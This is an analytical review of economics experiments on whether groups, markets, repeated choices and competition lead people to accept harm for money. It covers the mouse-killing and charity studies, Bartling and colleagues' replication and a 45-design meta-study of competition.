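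Choices followed beliefs closely. In the mouse groups, people who rated the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome 10 percentage points higher were 8.4 points less likely to choose the killing. Of the 17 people who guessed that nobody else in their group would take the money, only one took it, compared with 74 of the other 111.

This correlation does not prove that the beliefs caused the choices. Kind people may expect others to be kind, and so would refuse the money and also report a high chance that everyone else had refused. The outsiders' estimates don't rule this out, because two groups can hold the same beliefs on average even if each person's belief reflects their own character.

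Falk and colleagues estimate from the choices and beliefs that only 8.9 percent of participants would take the money if they decided alone about eight mice. The estimate assumes that people's concern for mice is unrelated to their beliefs about others. If kind people tend to expect others to be kind, it exaggerates how strongly beliefs affect choices. This may have happened, because 8.9 percent is far below the 46.0 percent who took the money when one mouse was at stake, and in 2017 Falk and Szech had thought it plausible that people don't mind killing eight mice much more than killing one.

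### Changing the beliefs from outside

Better evidence comes from a version of the charity experiment in which 240 people, again in groups of eight, decided one after another, knowing what the earlier members had done. Once anyone had taken the money, the donation was lost whatever later members did, so r was exactly 1. Of the 153 people who decided after that point, 145 took the money (94.8 percent). Of the 87 people who could still help to save the donation, only 28 took the money (32.2 percent).

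People were randomly assigned to groups and positions, so differences in character cannot explain a gap this large. But people who saw that the donation was lost also saw that someone else had been selfish, which may have made them feel less guilty about taking the money. The gap may therefore reflect both a higher r and a lower D.

Among first movers, 43.3 percent took the money, about the same share as among people deciding alone. On average, first movers thought there was a 31 percent chance that their choice would decide the outcome. Seventeen of them refused, but the donation survived in only two of their groups. When the same groups unexpectedly played again, 76.7 percent of first movers took the money. In the groups that chose simultaneously, the share rose from 58.3 to 70.8 percent in the second round, but it hardly changed among people deciding alone. Participants seem to have learned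 how little a refusal achieved, though some may also have resented giving up money while others kept theirs.

In *Pivotal or Popular*, Gee, Kiyawat and colleagues avoided much of this ambiguity by fixing both the number of other donors and the chance that a person's donation would trigger a matching gift. People whose donation would be pivotal were more than twice as likely to give.

### When one good act is enough

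The mouse groups could prevent the harm only if eight people refused to cause it. Often one person is enough, for instance when several employees know about a fraud and any of them could report it. Campos-Mercade (2022) studied such cases in *When are groups less moral than individuals?* People in these groups have a different excuse, which is that someone else will do the good deed.

Suppose that reporting costs a moral person the equivalent of 3 euros, that she values the result at 6, and that immoral people never report. If she is the only witness, she reports. With a second witness, she can gain 3 by reporting, or wait and gain 6 if the other person reports. Waiting is better if the other person is more than 50 percent likely to report. When most people are moral, each witness therefore ends up reporting half the time, and the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.5², or 75 percent.

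| Share of moral people | Chance of a report with one witness | Chance of a report with two witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 75% |
| 30% | 30% | 51% |

In the second row, moral people always report because they can't rely on anyone else, so the second witness helps. Groups do worse than individuals only when most people are moral.

Campos-Mercade ran an experiment with 378 people in Hamburg. Each had 10 euros and could pay 3 so that a recipient with nothing would get 5. He first recorded who paid when deciding alone, then placed these payers in pools of mostly other payers or mostly people who had not paid. Everyone knew who made up their pool in these terms.

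| People deciding for one recipient | Payers who paid again, in a pool of mostly non-payers | Payers who paid again, in a pool of mostly payers |
|---|---|---|
| One | about 85% | about 85% |
| Two | 69% | 52% |
| Three | 60% | 40% |

Being grouped with kind people made the Hamburg participants less generous when someone else could pay. This should not have happened if they had simply followed the majority or expected others to resemble themselves. A concern for being pivotal explains both this result and the behavior of the mouse groups. In the mouse groups, a member who expected the others to be kind had more reason to refuse, because the refusal might work. The same expectation gave people in Hamburg less reason to pay, because someone else probably would.

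Whether recipients did better with one decider or two also depended on how many of the pool's six members were payers. When all six were payers, a recipient was 18 percentage points more likely to get the money from one decider than from two. When only one was a payer, a recipient was 19 points more likely to get it from two deciders than from one. The advantage shifted from two deciders to one at about five payers.

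Campos-Mercade found a similar turning point, near 80 percent, in 80 earlier studies of whether bystanders help someone in need. In 48 of them, groups were more likely than individuals to help. He warns that chance errors in measuring how often lone bystanders help would by themselves produce part of this pattern.

### People who refuse whatever others do

Falk and colleagues divide participants into consequentialists, who respond to the chance that their choice decides the outcome, and deontologists, who refuse the money whatever the others do. They estimate that 13.6 percent of the people in the mouse groups were deontologists. This is close to the 17.9 percent who refused among those certain that their refusal would achieve nothing. In the charity groups, 3 of 17 such people refused when everyone decided simultaneously, and 8 of 153 refused when people decided in sequence and the donation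 was already lost.

The last figure is the most informative, because those 153 people knew that they could not change the outcome. Only about 5 percent of them had a D high enough to make them give up 10 euros. Some of that 5 percent may have made a mistake, although the screen showed the earlier choices prominently. A few deontologists may also be missing from the count, because someone who follows the rule "act as you would if you were deciding alone" would take the money in a group if he would take it alone.

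The group results suggest that many of the people who refused even 50 euros in 2013 did so because they strongly wanted to save the mouse, rather than because they were following a rule like Kant's. The wish to save the mouse loses its force if it will die anyway.

Bartling and Özdemir credited a strong social norm about donations for leprosy surgery with blocking the excuse. The excuse worked very well when Falk and colleagues used donations to children with cancer, although one might expect a similar norm to apply there. Falk and colleagues did not measure the norm, so their results do not refute the explanation, but they do show that a worthy victim is not enough to block the excuse.

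### Does trading make people weigh consequences?

If most people respond to consequences, markets might strengthen that habit by training people to compare costs and benefits. People who trade a lot would then find the replacement excuse more convincing outside markets too. Gehrlein tested the first step online with Nana Adrian and Ann-Kathrin Crede, and reports the test in *Experimental evidence on human choices in organizations and markets* (2019).

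About half of the 620 participants traded a fictional good in a double auction for ten rounds. The others copied meaningless text and then played a guessing game with the same expected earnings. Everyone then imagined a runaway boxcar heading for three workers. They could let it run, or open a trap door to drop a fourth worker in its path, killing him but saving the three.

Fifty-two percent of the traders chose to sacrifice the one worker, as did 50 percent of those who had played the guessing game. The margin of error is about 8 points, so trading had no large effect. In an earlier sample of 103 people who had played no game, only 35 percent made this choice. Something common to both games may have changed people's judgement, or the earlier sample may have included different kinds of people, since Gehrlein and his colleagues recruited it about a year before.

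Their market was harmless, lasted only a few minutes and had no detectable effect on a word test meant to pick up thoughts about markets, so the experiment can't rule out that years of commerce change how people reason. The dilemma was also imaginary and offered no personal gain. Most people in the sample that played no game refused to kill one worker to save three, while few people in the mouse groups kept to a rule when it cost them real money. Falk and colleagues suspect that imaginary dilemmas exaggerate how many people follow rules regardless of the consequences.

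### Eroded values or a different situation

By the definition used in the mouse experiments, the groups show moral erosion, because more people accepted the harm for 10 euros. But this could easily happen even if people cared about mice as much as before. In 2013, 71.9 percent of people with a price list accepted a mouse's death for 47.50 euros. If people care only about consequences and value eight mice at eight times one mouse, at least that many should take the money when a refusal costs 93 euros per mouse saved. In the groups, only 58.6 percent did. More people may have refused than this predicts because they overestimated their influence or disliked taking part in a killing.

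Being in a group might also have lowered D by letting people share the guilt. The sequential groups offer little sign of this, since people who could still save the donation took the money no more often than people deciding alone. But those who came later in the order had seen only generous choices, which may have made them more reluctant to be the first to take the money.

Falk and colleagues did not have group members decide alone after the group decision. *How Does Group-Decision Making Affect Subsequent Individual Behavior?* (2022) reports an experiment that did, but it used dictator games rather than a rule under which one selfish member is enough to produce the selfish outcome. Participants who had taken part in a group decision were more generous when they later decided alone, the opposite of what we would expect if group decisions caused lasting moral erosion.

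Unchanged values do not make the excuse a good one. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who hid Enron's losses, said that the company would have found someone else if he had refused, but that this did not excuse him. The excuse has another problem even if only consequences matter, since it is true for each person only because others act on it.

The estimates by Falk and colleagues can be used to trace how this happens. Suppose that all eight members start out believing that they are pivotal, then repeatedly correct their beliefs in light of what the others would do:

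| Step | Share taking the money | Resulting chance of being pivotal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 52% |
| 2 | 22% | 17% |
| 3 | 55% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 86% | about one in a million |

The few people who would take the money in any case make refusing less useful for everyone else. Some of the others then take it too, which makes refusing even less useful, until only the deontologists still refuse. This mechanism does not require beliefs and kindness to be unrelated, but the exact numbers depend on that doubtful assumption.

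Each participant's concern for the mice stays the same from one step to the next. By the same estimates, participants counted the death of eight mice as a loss of about 71 euros on average, while the average payment in the groups was less than 6 euros. Given how they valued the mice, most participants would have been better off if everyone had refused.

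## Reanalysis and replication of the mouse result, 2020 to 2023

People who decided in groups did more harm than people who decided alone, quite possibly without caring any less about the victims. Economists raised the same possibility about the 2013 mouse market, where Falk and Szech had interpreted the falling price of a mouse's life as a sign of moral decay. *Where to look for the morals in markets?* (Sutter, Huber and colleagues, 2019) examined whether falling prices are evidence of such decay. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir then challenged the main result, the difference in behavior between people who chose alone and people who traded.

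### Why prices fall

Suppose that a buyer and a seller can share 20 euros if they trade, and that each trade harms a third party. The five sellers insist on at least 2, 4, 6, 12 and 16 euros respectively, and so do the five buyers. At a price of 10 euros, which splits the money equally, three sellers and three buyers are willing to trade. They make three trades, and nobody has to offer a better price to find a partner.

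If three buyers leave, only the two who want at least 2 and 4 euros remain. Three sellers still want to trade at 10 euros, but only two can. The one left over offers to sell for 9, another offers 8, and this continues until the price is below 6 euros and the seller who wants at least 6 gives up. The price has dropped by more than 4 euros, although every trader has the same scruples as before.

If traders do lose their scruples, the price may not move. Suppose the original ten traders all halve their minimum shares. Sellers then accept lower prices and buyers accept higher ones, so the price stays around 10 euros, while the number of trades rises to five because everyone is now willing to trade.

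| Market | Price | Trades |
|---|---|---|
| Five sellers, five buyers | about €10 | 3 |
| The same ten traders with minimum shares halved | about €10 | 5 |
| Five sellers, two buyers, original minimum shares | falls from €10 to below €6 | 2 |

The number of trades is the better guide, but it can miss a loss of scruples on the crowded side of a market, which may affect only the price. If the traders in the last row halved their minimum shares, they would still make only two trades, but the price would fall to between 2 and 3 euros. Ordinary competition also affects the price, so researchers need a comparison market with the same numbers of buyers and sellers but no victim.

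Sutter and colleagues express this reasoning in a model, in which a trader insists on at least

t(g + h)

Here g is the dislike of an unequal split, h is the harm, and t, a number between 0 and 1, is how strongly the trader minds both. Without harm, the minimum share is less than half the money for everyone, so all possible trades go ahead. With enough harm, some traders want more than half, and the number of trades falls. The formula has no term for the chance of being replaced (r in the decision rule), so the traders in this model never use the replacement excuse.

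### Markets with and without a victim

Sutter and colleagues had 640 students in Innsbruck trade in groups of ten. A buyer and a seller who agreed on a price shared 21.40 euros. In half of the markets, their trade cancelled a donation of the same amount to UNICEF for measles vaccine, while in the other half it harmed nobody. Each group had five sellers and five buyers, six sellers and four buyers, or four sellers and six buyers. Everyone could make at most one trade in each of ten periods, one of which counted.

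When trading harmed nobody, students made at least about 98 percent of the possible trades in every kind of market. When trading cancelled donations, they made 67 percent in markets with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, 93 percent in markets with more buyers, and a share in between in markets with more sellers. All three reductions were statistically significant. In the markets where trading cancelled donations, 51 of the 320 students traded in at most two periods, compared with 6 of 320 in the harmless markets.

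Prices followed a different pattern. These are the estimated trends:

| Market | Price change per period, no victim | Price change per period, with a victim |
|---|---|---|
| Five sellers, five buyers | +7 cents | +5 cents |
| Six sellers, four buyers | −50 cents | −24 cents |
| Four sellers, six buyers | +33 cents | +29 cents |

The mouse market had nine sellers and seven buyers, so the second row is the closest match. Prices there fell twice as fast when trading harmed nobody as when it did harm, so a falling price does not measure moral decay. When there were more buyers than sellers, prices rose even though trading meant that children lost their vaccinations.

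The number of trades also showed no sign of moral decay. As prices fell in the markets with six sellers, buyers earned more from each trade, so reluctant buyers had a growing reason to give in. But trading did not increase over the ten periods, and it also stayed constant in the mouse market.

Falk and Szech also ran a harmless market, for university coupons, and prices there showed no significant trend. So a surplus of sellers does not always drive prices down. However, a coupon is worth something to its seller, whereas Sutter and colleagues compared two kinds of market that differed only in whether trading caused harm. Their comparison is cleaner, and it is enough to show that the decline in mouse prices needs no moral explanation.

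It is less certain whether the harm affects prices. The first version of the study, *Where to Look for the Morals in Markets?* (2016), concluded that it did not. The journal version concludes only that prices depend mostly on the market's structure, which is a safer claim. With six sellers, the estimated trends imply average prices of about 5.60 euros without a victim and 7.30 euros with one. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is based on only 24 markets.

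### Who can be replaced

In the markets with unequal numbers of buyers and sellers, each person on the smaller side who refused to trade reduced the number of trades by about 1.1. A refusal on the larger side reduced it by only 0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, because somebody else took the vacant place. But it moved the price about 1.60 euros closer to an equal split, since fewer people were left to undercut one another. Where sellers outnumber buyers, a seller who says that her refusal would save almost nobody is therefore roughly right about the number of trades, though a buyer who said the same would be wrong.

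Sutter and colleagues think this explains why trading fell most in the markets with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, where every refusal prevents one of five possible trades. In the unequal markets, only the four people on the smaller side can prevent a trade by refusing.

Much of this difference follows from the number of traders on each side of the market. If four in five students were willing to trade in either kind of market, they would make about 70 percent of the possible trades with five on each side, but 79 percent with six on one side and four on the other. The actual gap, between 67 and 93 percent, is wider. Some students may have traded more readily because they knew that others would replace them, or because people on the smaller side earned more. Either way, it is risky to infer people's morals by comparing trading volumes in markets with different ratios of buyers to sellers.

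Sutter and colleagues also looked for traits that predict how often a person trades when there is a victim. Generosity in a dictator game, gender, income and a liking for competition did not predict it. Students with more right-wing views traded more, as did those who had never given to charity or who objected to giving. Since the harm was a cancelled donation, some of these students may simply have had a lower opinion of charities.

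### One decision or ten

None of this affects Falk and Szech's main result, that people were more willing to accept a mouse's death when they traded than when they chose alone. But the traders also had ten periods instead of one. Bartling and colleagues separated these two differences by having participants either trade or decide alone, and do so either once or ten times. Of the 666 participants, 604 were in these four treatments and 62 rated the social norm.

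In the market treatments, two people had three minutes to agree on how to split 20 Swiss francs. They could make any number of offers in whole francs but had to demand less with each new one. If they agreed, the experimenters did not make a 60-franc donation for a leprosy patient's surgery. In the treatments without a market, one person decided and a partner had no say. The decider went through all 21 ways of splitting 20 francs with the partner, choosing each time between the money and the surgery, and a random draw determined which choice counted.

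The stakes, the number of people and the options were therefore the same with and without a market. All three had differed in the mouse experiment, and none of Falk and Szech's control treatments removed all three differences at once. Falk and Szech had also shown the gassing video immediately before the individual choice, whereas traders played a practice period between the video and the actual trading, and the shock may have faded in that time. Bartling and colleagues let traders practise before telling them about the harm.

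The table gives the share of people who accepted 10 francs or less:

| | Without a market | With a market |
|---|---|---|
| One period | 41.2% (42 of 102) | 41.8% (41 of 98) |
| Ten periods, by each person's lowest price | 69.4% (68 of 98) | 74.5% (79 of 106) |
| Ten periods, by each person's median price | 57.1% (56 of 98) | 56.6% (60 of 106) |

Falk and Szech compared people who decided alone once with people who traded ten times. For the same comparison, Bartling and colleagues found 41.2 percent and 74.5 percent, reproducing the original gap with a different victim and in a different country. But when the number of periods was the same, the market made no significant difference by any of the three measures.

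The differences between the two columns have margins of error of 12 to 14 percentage points. These results make a market effect as large as the 26 points in the mouse experiment very unlikely, but the study could easily have missed an effect of ten points. Bartling, Weber and Yao found a gap of 14 points in the market for clean and harmful products they set up in Switzerland, which is about the largest effect consistent with the one-period comparison.

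A trader who would accept 8 francs may be offered 12 and then be wrongly counted as wanting more than 10. To avoid this error, Bartling and colleagues also counted everyone who accepted any amount up to the maximum of 20 francs. For one period, the shares were 61.8 percent without a market and 56.1 percent with one. For ten periods, they were 78.6 percent without a market and 84.9 percent with one by lowest price, and 72.4 and 74.5 percent by median. None of these differences was significant. This measure still counts traders who waited for an offer and never got one as refusing, but that error is smaller.

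### The lowest of ten prices

Classifying each seller by his lowest price over ten periods, as Falk and Szech did, finds more willing people even if nobody's attitude changes.

Suppose a woman's price for giving up the surgery varies a little, and over ten periods she wants 12, 14, 9, 13, 12, 15, 11, 12, 14 and 12 francs. An experimenter who observes her in only one of these periods has a one-in-ten chance of seeing her accept 10 francs. If the experimenter instead uses her lowest price from all ten periods, 9 francs, she always counts as willing. In a large group of people like her, the share counted as willing would rise from 10 to 100 percent merely because the experimenter gave them more opportunities. Her median price of 12 francs describes her better than her lowest price does.

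In Bartling and colleagues' data, the choice of measure accounts for roughly half of the apparent erosion. Among people who decided alone, the share rose by 28 points between one period and ten when measured by lowest price, but by 16 points when measured by median price. In the market, it rose by 33 and 15 points, respectively.

Falk and Szech's median, which also showed a gap, covered only the periods in which a seller traded. A seller who refused nine times and sold once for 8 euros would have a median of 8 euros. Bartling and colleagues count periods in which a person neither made nor accepted an offer as refusals, so their median properly accounts for people who usually refuse.

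The remaining 15 or 16 points have a margin of error of about 14 points, so they are only just significant. Bartling and colleagues used one-sided tests, which look only for an increase and are easier to pass. The evidence that repetition makes people more willing in a typical period is much weaker than the jump from 41 to 69 percent suggests.

### People who waver

Bartling and colleagues examined the 98 people who decided alone ten times. They call 41 of them "stable" because they gave the same price in every period. Of these, 17 (41.5 percent) accepted 10 francs or less, almost exactly the share among people who decided once. The other 57, the "unstable" participants, changed their price at least once. Based on their lowest price, 51 of them (89.5 percent) were willing to accept 10 francs, compared with only 24 (42.1 percent) based on their highest price.

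Across the two groups, 41 of the 98 people accepted 10 francs in every period and 30 never did. The other 27 accepted in some periods but not others, and they account for the entire difference between the readings of the data that make participants look most and least scrupulous.

One possible reason is moral licensing, in which people who have behaved well feel entitled to behave worse afterwards. The opposite sequence is moral cleansing, in which someone makes up for a selfish act with a generous one. A person might also take the money early on, expecting to be generous later. In the decision rule, a licence temporarily lowers D, the discomfort of doing the act oneself, without changing the person's concern for the patient. Bartling and colleagues suggest this explanation but say their analysis is "not meant to be conclusive". They compare each person's highest and lowest prices, which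 ignores the order of the choices. A proper test would check whether a generous choice makes a selfish one more likely in the next period.

Another possible explanation is that people waver at random. If so, people who decide once should accept 10 francs about as often as people who decide ten times do in an average period. The published counts imply that between 51 and 62 percent of the 98 people who decided ten times accepted in an average period, but only 41.2 percent of those who decided once did. That lower figure matches the most scrupulous choices of the people who decided ten times. This fits licensing better than random wavering, since people who decide once have no other occasion to be good. However, the 41.2 percent has a margin of error of about ten points, so chance could account for part of the difference.

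People may also have wanted a compromise. Because only one period counted, someone who chose the surgery in seven periods and 10 francs in three gave the patient roughly a 70 percent chance and kept a 30 percent chance of the money for herself. She could not have done this with one decision. Judged by her lowest price, she looks callous, but she may have wanted this balance from the start and needed no licence for it.

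The share of participants who accepted 10 francs stayed about the same from the first period to the last, with and without a market, so they did not become steadily more selfish. Bartling and colleagues write that repeated play "causes the erosion of moral values", but erosion suggests a gradual loss, which they did not find. Participants seem to have been more willing to accept the money from the start, perhaps because they knew they would have nine more opportunities.

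### What remains of the mouse result

Bartling and colleagues conclude that neither their data nor Falk and Szech's support the claim that market interaction erodes moral values. This conclusion is fair for their own design, within the margins of error, but it is an inference for the mouse experiment, because nobody there decided alone ten times. The inference is strong, since Bartling and colleagues got almost the same figures as Falk and Szech when they repeated the original comparison in the leprosy experiment.

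Over the same ten periods, trading lowered the prices people would accept in Falk and Szech's coupon market much less than in their mouse market. If repetition matters because of licensing, it can explain this difference without any effect of the market, because selling a coupon requires no moral licence. Random wavering, by contrast, should have affected coupons too.

The results also weaken the idea that traders do more harm because they share the guilt. In the market treatments, two people had to consent before the patient lost the surgery, while in the other treatments one person decided alone. If sharing responsibility or being distracted by bargaining made people much more willing to do harm, the market figures should have been clearly higher.

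Bartling and colleagues did not test the replacement excuse, because they did not repeat the larger mouse market and nobody else could step in for either member of a pair. Their results therefore do not show what people do when a refusal may achieve nothing.

They stress that they have not shown markets to be harmless, and they cite Bartling, Weber and Yao's product market as evidence of possible harm. They conclude that "less is known about the effect of markets on morals than previously thought". The figures here are from their 2020 working paper, and the 2023 journal article states the same conclusion.

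Falk and Szech's published defence of the experiment, a reply to Breyer and Weimann, appeared in 2015, before the evidence on repetition. In August 2026, the economics database RePEc listed several dozen works citing Bartling and colleagues. None of the titles indicates a response from Falk and Szech or a direct replication, though the list may omit work published outside economics. Ziegler and colleagues adopted the main lesson by repeating individual decisions as often as trading, and they still found partial erosion in single-unit markets.

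Repetition also matters outside the laboratory, because people who profit from harm usually face the same choice many times. For example, a factory manager might decide every day whether to pay for safe disposal of a chemical or pour it into a river, and give in one day out of ten. His usual conduct determines the total damage if each discharge does a little, but if a single discharge kills all the fish, the damage depends on his worst day, which is closer to what Falk and Szech measured. He would have that worst day whether he sold in a competitive market or ran a public utility with no rivals.

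## Forty-five designs for one question, 2022 to 2023

Bartling and colleagues had shown that a conclusion about markets in general could depend on one design choice, in this case how often each person decided. Other teams had made different choices about victims, payments and rules.

In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) had 45 teams test at the same time whether competition affects moral behaviour, each with its own experiment. The teams decided for themselves what to count as competition and as moral behaviour. Averaging the published experiments would not have settled this question, because researchers who find no effect often don't publish.

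### From 95 proposals to one pool of participants

The organisers received 95 designs and drew 50 at random. Four teams then failed to deliver their software and a fifth design did not work online, which left 45. Over two weeks in January 2022, the organisers recruited 18,123 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They randomly assigned about 400 participants to each design, and split each group at random between a version with competition and one without.

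Before collecting any data, the organisers and each team registered their own analysis plans, so nobody could pick the most striking analysis afterwards. Every design counted towards the average, whatever its result.

Three of the designs give an idea of the range:

- Participants solved puzzles for five minutes and reported their own scores, earning 10 pence per answer. In the competitive version, those who reported more than a randomly chosen rival earned another 70 pence. The team measured how much people exaggerated.
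- Participants positioned sliders on a screen, and in the competitive version the best of 25 won £10. They then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.
- Groups of four turned words into numbers, and in the competitive version they received symbolic medals according to rank. Each person could then raise or lower the others' earnings by up to about 22 pence, at a cost of less than a penny.

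### How small the average effect is

Huber and colleagues express the results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group means measured in standard deviations. A negative value means that people behaved less morally when they competed. The average effect was −0.085 (95 percent interval −0.147 to −0.022) with each team's own analysis and −0.086 (−0.144 to −0.027) with one standard analysis for all the designs.

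Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small, and this effect is less than half that. If 50 out of 100 people behave selfishly when they are not competing, an effect of −0.086 means that about 54 out of 100 do so when they are. The interval runs from about one to seven extra selfish people per 100. If you picked one person from each group at random, the competitor would be the less moral one about 52 percent of the time.

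Huber and colleagues had decided in advance to call a result significant only if its p-value was below 0.005, a much stricter limit than the usual 0.05. The standard analysis gave a p-value of 0.004, which is significant under this rule, while the analysis based on the teams' own methods gave 0.008, which counts as "suggestive". The two estimates are practically the same, so this difference in labels matters little.

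Dropouts are a bigger worry. In four designs, people dropped out of one version noticeably more often than the other, so the people who finished each version may not have been comparable. Across the other 41 designs, the estimated effect shrinks to −0.066, and the evidence for it is only suggestive.

Under the strict significance threshold, four designs found a negative effect and one found a positive effect. The University of Innsbruck's *Morality and competition in science* uses the usual threshold and counts seven negative and two positive results. Most teams would therefore have reported no effect if they had published alone. This is unsurprising because a single team would need about 5,700 participants for a 90 percent chance of detecting an effect of −0.086.

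### When the designs themselves disagree

Even if competition had the same effect in every design, the 45 estimates would differ by chance, because each team observed only about 400 people. The average standard error, which measures this chance variation, was 0.108, but the estimates differed by much more than that. Huber and colleagues attribute the excess to design heterogeneity, which is variation in the true effect between reasonable experiments on the same question. When design heterogeneity is high, two teams could each test a million people and still reach opposite conclusions, both correct for their own experiment.

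Differences between participants can't explain the excess, because the organisers drew everyone from the same pool and assigned them at random. Differences in statistical method can't fully explain it either, because it remains when every design gets the same analysis. The standard deviation of the true effects was then 0.169, about 1.6 times the average standard error, compared with 0.185 under the teams' own methods.

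These figures give a rough forecast for a new design of the same kind. If true effects follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the average:

−0.086 ± 1.96 × 0.169, or from about −0.42 to 0.25

In the earlier example with 50 selfish people out of 100, competition could raise that number to 71 in one reasonable design and lower it to 38 in another. On the same assumption, competition would make people behave more morally in about three designs out of ten. The teams' own analyses give a slightly wider range, from −0.45 to 0.28. A new experiment with 400 people would also have chance error, so its estimate could fall between −0.48 and 0.31.

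Given this range, the two earlier experiments can disagree without either team having made a mistake. The rise from 46.0 to 72.2 percent in the mouse experiment corresponds to a d of about −0.53, more extreme than almost any true effect in the forecast. But the bilateral market had only 36 sellers, so the standard error was about 0.19, and a true effect of −0.35 could easily have produced this result. Bartling and colleagues found no market effect, but their margin of error was 12 to 14 percentage points, so their result is also compatible with an average effect of about four points.

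### What kind of immorality?

The average effect across designs depends on which designs are included. Just over half of the 45 designs measured cheating or deception, and these show a clearer effect than those about charity or generosity. The estimates below come from the standard analysis and hold the designs' other coded features constant.

| Behaviour measured | Designs | Estimated effect (d) | 95% interval |
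|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating or deception | 23 | −0.132 | −0.216 to −0.049 |
| Donations to charity | 9 | −0.005 | −0.133 to 0.123 |
| Generosity to other participants | 9 | 0.031 | −0.114 to 0.176 |
| Other | 4 | −0.246 | −0.446 to −0.046 |

If teams had proposed mostly donation experiments, the main finding might have been that competition has no effect. Donation experiments are also the most similar to the vaccine and leprosy experiments. But Huber and colleagues had not planned to compare types of behaviour, and the differences between them are only suggestive in one analysis and not even suggestive in the other.

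They also separated the 26 designs in which moral behaviour affected a person's chance of winning from the 19 in which it did not. In the puzzle contest, a false answer could win the 70-pence bonus, so competition raised the gain from cheating (m in the decision rule). In the slider experiment, keeping the 50 pence paid the same in both versions. If competition worked only by raising the gain from bad behaviour, its effect should be near zero in the 19 designs. The estimates were similar, at −0.095 for the 26 designs and −0.073 for the 19, though the second estimate is too imprecise to exclude zero.

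The coded features together explain only about 6 percent of the design heterogeneity. Most of it comes from other differences between the experiments, which nobody has identified yet. To identify them, researchers would have to vary one feature at a time.

### The designs that other teams trusted most

Some of the disagreement might come from poor designs. Before data collection, each team rated ten other designs from 0 to 10 on how informative a test of the question each would be. The teams did not know the results, so they could not favour designs whose results confirmed their own views.

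| Half of the designs | Average effect (d) | p-value | Standard deviation of true effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated higher | −0.043 | 0.159 | 0.098 |
| Rated lower | −0.132 | 0.008 | 0.212 |

In the half of the designs that experts rated higher, the effect was a third as large and not significant, according to a 2023 presentation by Huber and colleagues. But the two halves' averages differ by 0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.11, and across all 45 designs there was no significant relationship between rating and effect. The results therefore don't establish that competition only seems harmful in bad experiments. The ratings do weaken the case for a harmful effect, because the evidence is weakest among the designs that experts expected to be most informative.

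The true effects also varied less among the better-rated designs. For a new design of that quality, the same calculation as before gives a range from about −0.24 to 0.15, which still includes effects in both directions.

### Did losing make people dishonest?

The number-guessing game whose losers became less honest was one of these 45 designs. Pairs competed in the game, and then each person took an honesty test alone. A team member reports in The Conversation that competition had no significant effect overall (−0.1), but that the effect on losers was −0.34, while winners did not change.

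An effect of −0.34 is four times the average across the 45 designs. If losing causes this effect, the average understates it because it combines losers with winners. A contest with one prize for 25 people should then reduce moral behavior more than a contest between two, because a larger share of people lose.

But the team had not registered this analysis in advance. Researchers who split their participants in several ways after seeing the data will often find a striking difference in one group by chance. Winners and losers may also have differed beforehand if the game required any skill.

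Other evidence on losing is mixed. In an experiment with two rounds of competition, the economist Sarah Necker and a co-author found that people who lost the first round cheated more in the second, while winners tended to cheat less. But those losers were still competing, whereas the number-guessers took their honesty test alone. Colman and colleagues' dice game is a closer comparison, and it supports neither an effect of losing nor Schurr and Ritov's contrary claim about winners. The raw data from all 45 designs are public, so researchers could check whether losers also behaved worse in the other designs that announced a result.

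### Later checks

A year later, members of the same group reanalysed the data in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* (Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues, 2024). They found only one other project that had isolated design heterogeneity, a study by Landy and colleagues of five hypotheses in psychology. They calculated how many times larger the standard error of a single experiment should be once the choice of design is taken into account. This factor ranged from 1.92 to 10.44. The lowest value came from Huber and colleagues' standard analysis, so results varied less across the experiments on competition than across those on any of the other hypotheses.

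Holzmeister and colleagues also calculate how much a single significant result raises the probability that a hypothesis is true. Suppose that probability is 30 percent before a well-powered experiment supports the hypothesis. It rises to 88.5 percent if the design makes no difference. If allowing for the design doubles the standard error, as it roughly does for competition, the probability that the hypothesis holds in general rises only to 49.2 percent.

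Repeating the same design with different people changed results much less, though most of those people were Western students. Critics have disputed this estimate of how much results vary between populations, and Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al*, concede that the variation might be higher elsewhere. The dispute does not affect the finding about designs. In March 2026, a short and far from complete list of works citing Huber and colleagues in the RePEc database included no apparent reanalysis of the 45 designs.

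### What the contests left out

The organisers' rules excluded much of what makes competition dangerous in real life. An experiment could last at most 15 minutes. Everyone received £1.30, and bonuses could average no more than £1.70. Nobody could lose money or go bankrupt, so the designs could not test Shleifer's argument that competition makes good conduct unaffordable. Participants competed with strangers they would never meet again.

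Larger stakes could push the result in either direction, because a larger gain tempts people more but usually comes with more serious harm. Huber and colleagues think their restrictions made the designs more alike than those in the earlier literature. If so, the true variation is even greater than they estimate.

The project also provides little evidence about trading. Competition and trading can occur separately, since the puzzle solvers competed without a market and the pairs in the mouse experiment traded without competing. Participants arrived in batches of four, so a live auction with sixteen traders, like the larger mouse market, was impossible.

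Most of the designs probably gave participants no replacement excuse either. In the slider experiment, if a person gave her 50 pence to charity, nobody else could keep it. Likewise, if a participant reported her score honestly, no rival could lie in her place. In such designs, the chance of replacement (r in the decision rule) was zero with or without competition. By contrast, Falk and colleagues' sequential groups had replacement without competition.

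## Markets in which every trader can be replaced, 2020 to 2024

Ziegler and colleagues created a laboratory market in which traders competed and could replace one another. The single-unit markets of earlier studies had largely prevented such replacement.

### Why one item per trader matters

In a single-unit market where trading has finished, at least one member of every trading pair must be pivotal. If neither were, there would have been a spare seller to replace the seller and a spare buyer to replace the buyer. But these two could have traded with each other, so trading would not have finished. In the mouse market, which had nine sellers and seven buyers, the pivotal trader was usually the buyer.

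Now suppose that four sellers and three buyers are all willing to trade, and that only three trades are profitable. This is how many trades take place if some of them refuse:

| Who refuses | Everyone can trade one item | Everyone can trade three items |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 3 |
| One seller | 3 | 3 |
| One buyer | 2 | 3 |
| Three sellers and two buyers | 1 | 3 |

A buyer who refuses to trade prevents a trade when each trader is limited to one item. If any trader can serve the whole market, one person's refusal doesn't prevent any trades, so both buyers and sellers can use the replacement excuse.

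In the last row, one buyer and one seller without scruples can make all three trades while everyone else refuses. Ziegler and colleagues call this market selection, meaning that the least moral traders determine how much harm a market does. It can happen even if nobody makes excuses and everyone behaves as they would alone.

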